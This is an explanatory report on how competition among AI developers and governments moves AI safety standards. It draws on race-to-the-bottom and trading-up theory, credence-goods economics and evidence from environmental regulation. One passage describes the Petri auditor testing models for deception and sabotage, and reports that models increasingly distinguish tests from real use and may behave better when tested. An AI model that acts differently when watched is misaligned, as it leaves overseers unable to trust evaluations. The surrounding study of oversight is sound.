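# Whether market competition raises or lowers AI safety standards

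## What a safety standard is, and how competition could move it

An AI safety standard is a level of testing, safeguards, reliability, disclosure or caution about speed that a company meets or a law requires. Meeting one takes money and time, so competition among the companies that build AI models could change the standards. Two theories, both older than the AI industry, predict opposite effects. In a race to the bottom, competitors lower a standard in turn because each would lose business by keeping it. In trading up, they raise it because they must meet a higher standard to reach a valuable market or group of buyers.

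Public argument often treats "safety" as one quantity that rises or falls. There are at least five, and competition need not move them together.

### Five kinds of standard

Reliability for the user means that a model does what its customer asked without costly mistakes. Competition seems most likely to raise this standard, because the customer who pays for the model also suffers when it fails. A law firm that files a brief with invented citations bears much of the damage itself, and should be willing to pay more for a model that invents fewer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this mechanism formally. Firms that build products on a model incur safety-related costs, so the model's provider can charge them higher access fees for a safer one, and competition among those firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The incentive covers only the costs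 that the firms themselves bear. Direct evidence of what buyers want is limited. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, a note from the market analysts Futurum Group, says that business buyers are turning their attention to reliability and security, but the survey figures it gives don't measure that shift. The 820 decision makers surveyed most often judged AI by productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%). A buyer who cares mainly about cost may accept a cheaper model that is wrong more often.

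Safeguards against misuse include refusing dangerous requests and monitoring accounts for abuse. The customer and the victim of misuse are usually different people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images made of a real person without consent. The person depicted suffers the psychological and social harm. A developer that blocks such requests wins few sales by doing so and loses some honest customers whose requests the filter refuses by mistake, so a rival with looser safeguards can take business.

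However, some buyers do reward restraint. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that hours later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Within days Anthropic had climbed to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. Its refusal apparently appealed to many small buyers even though a large one punished it, but downloads in a week of headlines are weak evidence of lasting demand.

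A developer that delays a model for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how firms decide when to release. In the model, first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share that comes from releasing before rivals, can lead firms to release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more similar. A firm may also wait to learn from what happens to the first firm to release.

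Rinehart (2026) argues more optimistically, in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, that the pressure to release new models has given developers a strong reason to build better tools for checking them. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage and other behaviour its developers do not want, while a second model scores the result. Unwanted behaviour on this measure fell substantially during 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved, but Rinehart calls xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "a different story altogether". The trend is encouraging, but it does not show that rivalry was the cause, because the same firms might have built the same tools without it. The scores may also be misleading, because Bengio and colleagues find that models have become more likely to distinguish a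 test from real use, and a model that can do this may behave better in the test than in real use.

Disclosure covers what a developer publishes about its models, including test results, incidents and training data. Rivals can read whatever a developer publishes, which gives it a reason to publish less. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep their training data private, such as intellectual property and security, but add that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Competition could increase disclosure when buyers ask competing suppliers for their safety documents. Some kinds of disclosure have spread among rivals. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety policy, which sets out a developer's rules for testing its strongest models and its plans for responding if they prove dangerous. Evidence on how well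 these policies work remains limited.

Speed of development is the least familiar of the five, because a developer meets the standard by holding back. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a firm that spends more on moving faster has less to spend on making its systems safer. How hard competition pushes towards speed depends on how close the race is. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, suggests thinking of competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a firm's chance of winning rises with each extra unit it invests while its rival's investment stays fixed. The slope is nearly flat for a firm far ahead or far behind, so caution barely reduces its chance of winning, but it can be steep when firms are level. Rivalry for customers gives a developer few reasons to slow down, since most customers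 would like the better model sooner. This is why proposals for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, usually involve several developers acting together.

### Who competes, and who sets the standard

Governments compete as well as firms, for investment and strategic advantage, and they can lower or raise legal standards. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this competition could weaken safety rules. A country may hesitate to adopt measures that slow its own developers if it believes other countries will not adopt comparable ones, and firms may relocate to avoid stricter rules. The United States offers an example of the first concern. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recall that President Trump, soon after taking office, rescinded an order by President Biden that had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies.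 The White House later released an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation. Arbel and Tokson deny that the rivalry with China is a race, or that it is worth running. If they are right, a government can lower a standard because it has misread the competition it faces.

Competition can weaken a legal minimum and a firm's own practice at very different rates. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever its board agrees, but it has to persuade a legislature to change a law, or move to avoid it. A firm's practice may therefore stay well above the legal minimum for years before a rival gives the firm a reason to lower it. Anthropic has both kinds of standard. Its Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety commitments, lists its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety policy first published in September 2023, beside a Frontier Compliance Framework,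 which deals with its legal duties.

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) criticizes voluntary codes because they are only as good as their least careful participant and nobody enforces them. It proposes an enforced common minimum and a market in which buyers reward firms that exceed it. On this view, competition raises safety standards when such a minimum exists and lowers them when it doesn't.

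Besides law and a firm's own practice, a safety standard can take the form of rules that an industry writes for itself. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with other leading developers on a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies envisaged a body similar to the self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. Such a body could stop its members from undercutting each other on safety, but it could also let the largest firms write rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet.

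### Externalities, credence qualities and ratchets

Three ideas from economics help to predict which way a standard will go.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Externalities make a safeguard's value to society differ from its private return to the firm. The private return is what the firm gains in sales and avoided liability, minus the safeguard's cost and the customers it drives away. Suppose a misuse filter costs a developer $2 million a year, drives away customers worth $1 million and attracts others worth $500,000. The private return is a loss of $2.5 million, even if the filter prevents $50 million of harm to strangers. If courts would otherwise have made the developer pay for a tenth of that harm, the filter saves it $5 million in liability and the return becomes a gain of $2.5 million. Liability law can therefore make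 a safeguard profitable, but its reach is currently uncertain. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that the developer of the model, the firm that built a product on it, and the user share responsibility.

A credence quality is one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), adding it to an older classification. Dulleck, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrates the older classes with petrol, whose quality everyone knows; clothes, which a shopper has to inspect before buying; and wine, whose quality a drinker learns by drinking it. Car repair is the usual example of a credence good, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

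AI models mix these qualities. A programmer soon finds out whether a model writes working code, but cannot know how carefully the developer tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the developer deletes customers' data as it promised. Reliability is partly a credence quality too, at least for failures so rare that an ordinary customer never encounters one. When buyers cannot see a quality, a firm that pays for it cannot easily charge more and can be undercut by firms that skip it, even if buyers care a great deal about safety. An outside party that buyers trust, such as an auditor or a regulator, could help by checking the quality and publishing the result before they buy.

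A ratchet is a change in safety standards, up or down, that is hard to reverse once rivals have matched it. A passing change is easy to mistake for a ratchet, so good evidence of one would show three things. First, rivals adopt the new level. Second, the level holds after the circumstances that produced it have gone, for instance when a firm loses its lead or money gets tight. Third, something identifiable makes it hard to go back, such as contracts that specify the new level, a law that requires it, or customers who leave when a firm departs from it. Without the third, a standard that has held for a few years may not have faced a serious test yet.

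Anthropic had committed to pausing work on a model that it might class as dangerous. In February 2026, it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*. In the revised text, quoted by Axios, Anthropic promises delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The change came less than two and a half years after the policy first appeared, so the original commitment did not work as an upward ratchet. It is harder to say whether the revision began a downward one, which would require rivals to loosen their own policies in response and Anthropic to find that it could not tighten its policy again when it wanted to.

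### The AI market in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead with closed models, which customers can use but cannot download. Behind them are the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and alter. Many of these developers are Chinese, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that their lower prices are eroding the American companies' commercial advantage while those companies warn of danger. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion by September, up from $33 billion a year earlier. It puts Anthropic's share of what businesses pay to connect their own software to models at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, with open models at 4% of spending but 19% of usage. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and other measures rank the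 companies differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that among 162 businesses that named a main platform for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April, according to spending records from more than 50,000 American businesses, 34.4% paid for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that about 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Governments are also customers, as the dispute with the Defense Department showed. Investors add pressure too. On November 19 Anthropic listed its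 shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history.

Heads of AI companies disagree about how competition affects safety. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks competition and legal liability already give firms enough reason to build safe AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants development paced so that safeguards can keep up. Each could be right about a different standard, for example Zuckerberg about reliability and Amodei about speed. The question is therefore which standards competition raises or lowers, and under what conditions. The conditions most likely to matter are who bears the harm, whether buyers can see the quality of what they are buying, how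 close the rivals are, and whether a law or a large buyer sets a minimum standard.

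## 1933 to 1995: The theories of the race to the bottom and of trading up

The idea of a race to the bottom entered American law through a dispute about chain stores. In 1931 Florida introduced a licence fee that rose with the number of shops a company owned, to protect independent retailers. Thirteen corporations sued, and in *Liggett v. Lee* the US Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Brandeis (1933) argued in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* that a state could set whatever terms it liked for doing business as a corporation. To explain why Florida might want strict terms, he described how other states had abandoned theirs.

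### States competing for corporate charters

A charter is the legal grant that creates a corporation. An American company can take its charter from one state and do all its business in others. For much of the nineteenth century the states capped how much capital a corporation could have and barred it from owning shares in other corporations. New York's cap for business corporations was $2 million until 1881 and then $5 million. New Jersey offered looser terms and earned revenue from the companies that came. New York removed its cap in 1890, after companies had begun to leave. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have gone there. New York loosened its general law again later that year, but companies kept leaving. New Jersey chartered 1,336 corporations in the first seven months of 1899.

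Brandeis wrote that "the race was one not of diligence but of laxity." His main claim was that the large industrial states gave up their limits because they had come to see them as futile, not because they had stopped believing in them.

This race was probably easy to start for two reasons. Moving a charter costs very little, because the factory, staff and customers stay where they are. New Jersey also kept the revenue from its charters, while much of the harm Brandeis feared from giant corporations would fall on people in other states. A race should be slower where moving is expensive, or where the harm falls on people in the jurisdiction that loosens its rules.

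In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary made a similar case against Delaware, where many large companies had chosen to incorporate. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) recounts the debate that followed. Cary feared that states were harming shareholders by competing to please managers, who choose where to incorporate, and he called for a federal minimum standard. Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied that managers who chose a state with bad law would hurt themselves, because investors would be slower to lend them money, the share price would fall and a takeover would become more likely.

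Swire points out that Cary and Winter both thought competition had made corporate law laxer, but only Cary thought this was bad. "Race to the bottom" can mean either that a standard falls or that people end up worse off. Swire calls the first a race to laxity and the second a race to undesirability. The distinction matters for AI too, because a developer that drops a useless test lowers a standard without harming anyone.

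### Whether competition between governments does harm

The usual argument that competition does harm is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off. In Swire's illustration, two identical states have set their pollution rules at seven on a ten-point scale, the level that suits their residents. The second state relaxes its rules to attract factories from the first, which then relaxes its own to win them back. Both end up at four, with as many factories as before and dirtier air. A federal minimum of seven would prevent this. In *When Is Two a Crowd?*, Adler quotes a description of this argument as a central underpinning of federal environmental regulation in the United States.

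Economists had a more favourable view of competition between governments. In 1956 Charles Tiebout argued that people can choose towns much as they choose shops. According to the Forum of Federations' summary of the models that followed, people "vote with their feet", which forces governments to cut waste and provide the services that residents want. This argument depends on people being able to move, but the worry about pollution is that factories move while the people who breathe their smoke stay where they are.

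Oates and Schwab took up this second case in 1988 in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*. In their model, capital moves freely to wherever it earns most after tax, and workers stay put. Each jurisdiction chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. More capital raises wages, so a jurisdiction has a reason to attract it. Even so, competing jurisdictions choose the socially optimal level of pollution.

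The result depends on the tax on capital, which competition drives down to the cost of the public services that the capital uses. A new factory then brings the government no surplus revenue and benefits residents only through higher wages. Residents will accept more pollution only until the extra wages are worth as much to them as the clean air they give up. If a slightly stricter limit would cost each resident $100 in wages, for example, they would adopt it when they value the cleaner air at $120 but not at $80. No jurisdiction gains by loosening its limit beyond the point where the wages and the clean air are equal in value, whatever its neighbours do.

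Oates and Schwab find that if the government does make a net profit from each factory, it will relax its pollution rules too far in order to attract more of them. They also find distortions where residents differ from one another. Brandeis's example seems to fit the first case. New Jersey earned revenue from each charter and needed to provide little in return, so it had good reason to keep loosening its law.

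The legal scholar Richard Revesz used the model in 1992 to attack the case for federal minimum standards. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, restates the argument in four steps. First, states that compete for factories are selling the right to locate there, and competition among sellers usually benefits society. Second, in the leading economic model, competition for factories does benefit society. Third, where the model's assumptions fail, competition may produce rules that are too strict as easily as rules that are too lax. For example, standards can be too lax when a firm has market power and too strict when a state does. Fourth, a federal minimum may only move the competition elsewhere.

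In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) illustrates the last step with two states equally attractive to industry. One has weak pollution rules and strong worker protection, and the other has the reverse. If the federal government imposes strong pollution rules on both, the first state becomes the more expensive place to operate and naturally responds by weakening worker protection. Similarly, a law that fixes how AI developers test their models could lead them to spend less on monitoring. This risk is real, but it doesn't defeat the case for a minimum standard. Revesz accepts that a federal rule is worthwhile if its benefits exceed the damage it shifts elsewhere, and a law can start with the standards that prevent the most harm.

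In his reply to Revesz, Swire disputes the model's assumptions that no pollution crosses a border, that officials can measure the costs and benefits of every rule, and that they faithfully do what residents want. If wages are easy to count and illness twenty years later is not, a state may set its standards too low even without a prisoner's dilemma. Organised industries may also have more influence than the many people who each suffer a little. Swire allows that these failures can also make standards too strict, as when residents block a waste plant near their homes whose total benefits exceed its costs.

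Revesz agrees about pollution that crosses state borders but treats it as a separate problem. A state can keep its own air clean and still send smoke to its neighbours by putting factories near the border. After the Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on local air pollution, firms could help meet them by building taller chimneys. The number of American chimneys above 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 in 1985. No state had to relax its rules for this to happen. A safety standard can therefore be too low simply because the harm falls on outsiders, and competition then adds to the problem.

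### Sellers competing for buyers who cannot see quality

Companies can also undercut each other when no government is involved. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how this happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. In a version of Akerlof's example, owners value their used cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see quality, every car would sell. Since they can't, they offer a single price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car for sale is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If buyers offer $750 instead, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is then worth only about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so trade stops.

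The owners in Akerlof's model cannot change the quality of their cars, but sellers who can, as AI developers can with their products, have less reason to pay for quality that buyers cannot judge. Hayne Leland (1979) extended the analysis to minimum quality standards, such as medical licences, and found that they can leave people better off in such markets. He also warned that an industry allowed to set its own minimum may choose the wrong one, because a high minimum keeps out competitors and holds up prices.

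Lecture notes from MIT set Akerlof's result beside its rough inverse, the full disclosure principle, which applies when sellers can prove their quality. The best seller does so, and buyers then think less of those that stay silent. The next best seller then has a reason to come forward, and so on down to the worst. The principle needs proof that is cheap and believable. A developer can easily publish a statement that it tested a model thoroughly, but buyers have no easy way to check it.

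Reputation may keep quality up where a firm cannot prove its quality to buyers. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) considered a firm whose customers discover poor quality only after they have bought. The firm can make a quick profit by skimping, but it will resist if customers pay a premium above cost, because it would lose that premium on all its future sales once they found out. Suppose skimping saves $10 million before customers notice, and the interest rate is 10%. A premium of $1 million a year is then just enough to deter skimping, since a permanent income of $1 million a year is worth $10 million today.

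Carl Shapiro (1983) treated the premium as the return on an investment. A new firm has to sell good products at a loss until customers learn to trust it, and the premium later repays that loss. The more slowly customers learn, the larger the premium must be. If skimping saves $10 million a year and customers take ten years to notice, the same arithmetic requires a premium of about $16 million a year, which is more than the quality itself costs. No premium is large enough to make skimping unprofitable for a credence quality, which customers never learn about.

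Reputation should therefore do much more to keep a model reliable for programmers who use it every day than to keep firms testing for rare catastrophes. Shapiro's analysis also supports combining reputation with a legal minimum for quality. A firm can then cut quality only to the minimum, so it saves less by skimping, and customers can pay a smaller premium to keep it honest.

### Vogel's account of trading up

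By the early 1990s many environmentalists expected free trade to set off a race to the bottom between countries. The political scientist David Vogel disputed this in *Trading Up* (1995). He described what he called the California effect, in which strict standards spread from a large jurisdiction to its trading partners. Vogel and Kagan restate his account in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002).

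Trading up begins when a large, rich market sets a strict rule for products sold there. Foreign firms that export to it comply to keep access to it. They then make either two versions of the product or a single version that costs more to make than their local rivals' products. A similar rule at home would let them make one version on a larger scale and would force those rivals to bear the same costs. The exporters therefore stop opposing the rule and may campaign for it alongside environmental or consumer groups. Economists call this an alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, after two groups that gained from bans on selling alcohol, one for moral reasons and the other for profit. Finally, the home government adopts the rule.

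Swire finds another mechanism in Vogel's work that Vogel himself emphasizes less. Once firms have met a strict rule in one place, they can no longer argue convincingly elsewhere that compliance is impossible or ruinously expensive. Vogel's leading example was California's limits on car emissions, which Congress extended to the whole country in 1990.

A firm may raise its own standard to keep its access to a foreign market, even if the law at home does not change. Anu Bradford later gave separate names to changes in firms' standards and changes in law in her work on the Brussels effect, the spread of European Union rules abroad.

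Vogel contrasted the California effect with the "Delaware effect", in which jurisdictions loosen their rules to attract companies. A company that dislikes Delaware's charter terms can get a charter in another state and keep all its customers. But California controls access to its own buyers, so a company that wants to sell to them must meet the state's standards wherever it is chartered.

Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the California effect more likely:

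- The rule applies to the product itself and not to the way the firm makes it.
- The strict market is large compared with the exporter's home market.
- Complying costs little compared with the value of access.
- The exporter's main foreign market has much stricter rules than its home country.

The first condition excludes many rules. Fritz Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan quote, observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive pollution controls. Buyers have no reason to prefer the cleaner steel, and trade law often prevents the importing country from treating the two differently. Swire argues that most environmental law therefore falls outside Vogel's theory, including limits on factory smoke and the protection of forests and wetlands. Vogel and Kagan answer that firms that already know how to meet strict process rules may lobby for them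 elsewhere to handicap less experienced rivals. They leave open whether this outweighs the usual business pressure for weaker rules.

Under this distinction, a rule about which requests a model must refuse resembles a product standard because it concerns what the customer receives. A rule about how fast a developer may train its next model is more like a process standard. The California effect should therefore be stronger for the refusal rule. Swire adds that even product rules become less effective when buyers can shop across the border, which could matter for models that anyone can download.

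The theory also assumes that the country with the large market favours strict rules. Vogel and Kagan note that richer countries generally do favour strict consumer and environmental protection, but that a country such as the United States may prefer looser rules in finance and telecommunications and spread those instead.

### The private return to a safeguard

These theories all turn on what a firm gains or loses by keeping a standard when its rivals do not. For a single safeguard, the private return can be written as a sum:

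R = G + λH − C − F

G is the profit margin the firm gains from buyers who can see the safeguard and value it. H is the harm the safeguard prevents, and λ is the share of that harm the firm would otherwise have to pay for, through the courts or in some other way. C is the cost of the safeguard. F, for friction, is the margin lost when the safeguard inconveniences buyers and they leave.

The social return counts all the prevented harm, minus the cost of the safeguard and the inconvenience to users. It leaves out G and F, because a margin that moves between firms is not a gain or loss to society. The two returns differ most when λ is small, as it usually is when the victims are strangers.

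In an invented example, two equal developers sell similar models, and each is considering a system that detects fraudsters who use its model. The buyers who would pay for this protection are worth $10 million a year in margin, but only 20% of them can tell whether a developer really has the system, so G is $2 million. The system prevents $60 million of harm a year, 5% of which, or $3 million, the courts would otherwise make the developer pay. It costs $2 million to run. It also blocks some honest customers by mistake, and the developer loses $5 million of margin from those who leave. The table shows a developer's yearly return, in millions of dollars, if it alone adopts the system, first with these figures and then with one term changed at a time.

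| Case | G | λH | C | F | Private return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| Visibility: a trusted audit lets 60% of those buyers see the system | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | +2 |
| Liability: the developer pays for 10% of the harm | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Friction: fewer mistaken blocks | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +2 |

At the starting point the developer rejects the system, but any one of the three changes would reverse that decision. If the mistaken blocks cost users $4 million in lost time and work, the social return at the starting point is $54 million. In practice some fraudsters would move to the rival's model, which would reduce the social return when one developer acts alone. The developer's private return would not fall, because it would still avoid the liability.

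The same figures can produce either a race to the bottom or trading up. Suppose both developers start with the safeguard and customers only move between the two. No customer has a reason to switch, so each developer saves $3 million in liability at a cost of $2 million and is $1 million better off than if neither had the safeguard. But either could do better by dropping it. That developer would win $5 million of margin from its rival's inconvenienced customers and save the $2 million running cost, while losing $2 million from buyers who value the safeguard and paying $3 million in liability, for a net gain of $2 million. Its rival would then be $2 million a year worse off than if neither had the safeguard, so it would drop it too.

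With the audit in place, a developer that dropped the system would lose $6 million of margin, rather than $2 million, from buyers who value the system, and would end up $2 million worse off. Both developers therefore keep it. If neither had the system at first, the first to adopt it would gain $2 million, half of it at its rival's expense, and the rival would then adopt it too. A large market that refused entry to models without the system would have a similar effect, because developers would need the system to sell there.

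A law that required both developers to have the system would also end the race where it started, and both should welcome it, because each would be $1 million better off than if neither had the system. But if the courts held developers liable for only 1% of the harm, the system would save each of them $600,000 and cost $2 million. Both would have a reason to oppose the law, even though the system would prevent just as much harm.

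## 1970 to 2026: Environmental standards under trade and competition

Vogel based his theory of trading up largely on car exhaust limits, and researchers have since tested it on many more countries and other kinds of rules. Exhaust limits are also a fair place to look for a race to the bottom, because cleaner cars cost more to build and most of the people who breathe the fumes did not buy the car.

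### How California's limits spread

California set its first limits on car exhaust in 1966 because of smog, especially around Los Angeles, according to Reichmuth's *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)* (2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for the rules. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits for new cars but made an exception for California (Congressional Research Service, *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver*, 2025). California must ask the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver of the ban each time it wants a stricter rule.

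States other than California cannot write their own car emission limits, but since 1977 they have been able to copy California's exactly. Car makers therefore face at most two sets of rules in the United States. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted some or all of California's standards, according to *U.S. House Passes Congressional Review Act Resolutions*, a briefing by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Congressional Research Service quotes California's estimate that it and these states had more than 40% of new car and light truck registrations in 2023. California alone has little more than a tenth. Much of its influence over car makers therefore comes from the federal law that lets other states adopt its standards.

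The limits reached Europe through trade. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) reports that by the 1980s California took half of the cars Germany exported to the United States. German makers had already paid to meet California's standards and did not want to compete at home with cheaper, dirtier imports. They joined the German environmental movement, which was alarmed about acid rain, in pressing for strict limits across the European Community. In 1992 the Community introduced Euro 1, which in practice required petrol cars to have catalytic converters. Europe has tightened the limits several times since, and many developing countries, including China and South Africa, have based their own rules on the Euro series.

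### Exports and car standards in developing countries

The German case could be an exception. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, looked for the same pattern in up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country's limits for new petrol cars from 0, for no national standard or one weaker than Euro 1, to 4, for the equivalent of Euro 4. They then measured how far each country's car industry depended on strict foreign markets, by multiplying its exports of cars and parts to each destination by the destination's own grade and adding up the results:

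exposure of country *i* = Σ (exports from *i* to *k* × standard in *k*)

Suppose a country sells $2 billion of parts to a market that requires Euro 4 and $1 billion to a market with no standard. Its exposure is 8. If the second market also adopts Euro 4, its exposure rises to 12, although the country exports no more than before.

Perkins and Neumayer first compared countries' standards in 2008 with their exports and foreign investment over the previous five years. After adjusting for income and the number of cars on the road, they found that countries with exposure one standard deviation higher had 90% higher odds of a standard one grade stricter. That would raise an even chance of having the stricter standard to about 66%. They also expected foreign investment in a country's car industry to lead to stricter standards, because multinational makers that already build cleaner engines gain when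 the law makes local rivals do the same. An increase of one standard deviation in this investment went with 45% higher odds.

Next they followed each country from 1993 to 2008, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries and of worldwide trends. When a country's export markets became stricter or took more of its cars, its own standard still tended to rise the following year. Foreign investment no longer had a detectable effect, but they reasonably put little weight on this result because the investment data have many gaps. In the first comparison, the effect of investment had also stopped being statistically significant once they allowed for each country's general openness to trade and investment. The evidence on investment is therefore much weaker than the evidence on exports.

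The export result is good evidence for trading up, but it does not prove that exports caused the stricter rules. Perkins and Neumayer suggest that a government may tighten its rules to prepare its firms for foreign markets. Their measure also mixes the strictness of the rules in a country's export markets with the size of its industry. A country that sells $8 billion of parts to a market with Euro 1 also has an exposure of 8, and large car industries may lead to strict rules for other reasons.

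### Why product rules travel more easily than factory rules

Exhaust limits are unusually easy to spread between countries. An inspector can test a car at the border, and world trade rules generally let a country refuse one that is too dirty. Carmakers in strict and lax countries alike also have a reason to want the same limits everywhere. Licensing a new model is very expensive, as Holzinger and Sommerer point out in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, so firms would rather do it once.

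Rules on how a factory operates have none of these advantages, as Scharpf's steel example showed. A factory that treats its workers well gains no extra access to the market, but its costs are higher than its rivals'.

Some environmental standards spread through trade because importers that cannot see how a distant factory operates ask for a certificate. ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. Certified firms must set their own targets, train staff and audit their progress, but the standard does not limit how much they pollute. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied its adoption in 108 countries over seven years. They found, as Greenhill and colleagues summarise it, that adoption in exporting countries was strongly associated with adoption in the countries they sold to. Certification may do little to reduce pollution,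 however. Perkins and Neumayer cite a growing body of research in which private environmental codes have little or no effect on how much their members pollute.

Greenhill and colleagues asked whether labour rights spread in the same way, using 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. They scored each country's laws and practices separately on 37 kinds of violation of workers' rights to organise, bargain collectively and strike. Who a country exported to mattered more than how much it traded. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for workers tended to have stronger labour laws. The link with practice was weaker, probably because a law costs little to pass and foreign customers can read it, whereas enforcement is expensive and hard to observe from abroad.

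Customers' influence should also lower a country's labour standards if its exports shift towards buyers with weak labour rights. Average labour standards in the 90 countries fell slightly over the period, so strict customers may only have slowed the decline.

Cambodia is the best example of a factory rule spreading. From 1999 to 2004 the United States let it export more clothing in return for enforcing its own labour laws, and monitors from the International Labour Organization checked the factories. Textiles and clothing made up 80% of Cambodia's export income. Compliance was incomplete, but the studies that Greenhill and colleagues cite found widespread respect for collective rights. Voluntary schemes may achieve less. Greenhill and colleagues also cite a study of Rugmark, a voluntary label meant to end child labour in the Indian carpet industry, which found little evidence of a significant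 effect on labour practices. The study also described a general weakness of schemes in which firms choose and pay their own auditors, which is that a firm can pick the most lenient one. Audits of AI developers would have the same weakness if the developers hired the auditors.

### Evidence against a general race in either direction

Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, tested whether other states follow California on environmental policy beyond cars, using data on the cost of reducing pollution in each state from 1977 to 1994. They assumed yardstick competition, in which voters judge their own government by comparing it with others, so a state that fell behind an admired leader would come under pressure to catch up. They found that California played at best a minor role, and even its immediate neighbours did not seem to follow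 its lead.

This seriously limits the California effect, because California's car rules were spreading during these years. The likely explanation is that factories bear most of the costs in question, and a factory in Nevada can sell to Californians without meeting California's factory rules. The finding also counts against a looser version of Vogel's theory, in which a leading state raises standards elsewhere simply by showing that they are affordable, because California's example apparently had little effect where the state did not control access to a market.

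Holzinger and Sommerer tested both theories by counting changes in the rules. They followed 17 environmental limits in 24 countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2005. Governments made 918 changes, 865 of which introduced or tightened a limit. Few of the 53 downward changes look like a response to competition. Sixteen resulted from a new way of measuring nitrogen oxides from cars. Many others were made in Mexico and Eastern European countries, several of which had kept very strict limits on paper without enforcing them. The table groups the counts by kind of limit.

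| Kind of limit | Changes | Tightened or introduced | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Products, such as cars and petrol | 569 | 550 | 97% |
| Factories and power stations | 253 | 229 | 91% |
| Little effect on trade, such as recycling targets | 96 | 86 | 90% |

Trading up cannot explain most of the rise in standards here, although there was no race to the bottom. Trading up should have had little effect on factory limits and none on recycling targets, yet governments tightened both almost as consistently as product limits. Membership of the European Union helped to predict how often a country tightened its rules, but openness to trade did not. Low trade barriers were associated with more tightening of product rules, but the link weakened once Holzinger and Sommerer allowed for other causes.

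They suggest that firms and governments avoided competing over standards by agreeing on common ones in Brussels. A common limit works like a legal cartel, since no member can undercut the others. The two developers in the earlier example would have welcomed a law on fraud detection for the same reason. The data cannot separate this motive from others, such as the need to control pollution that crosses borders.

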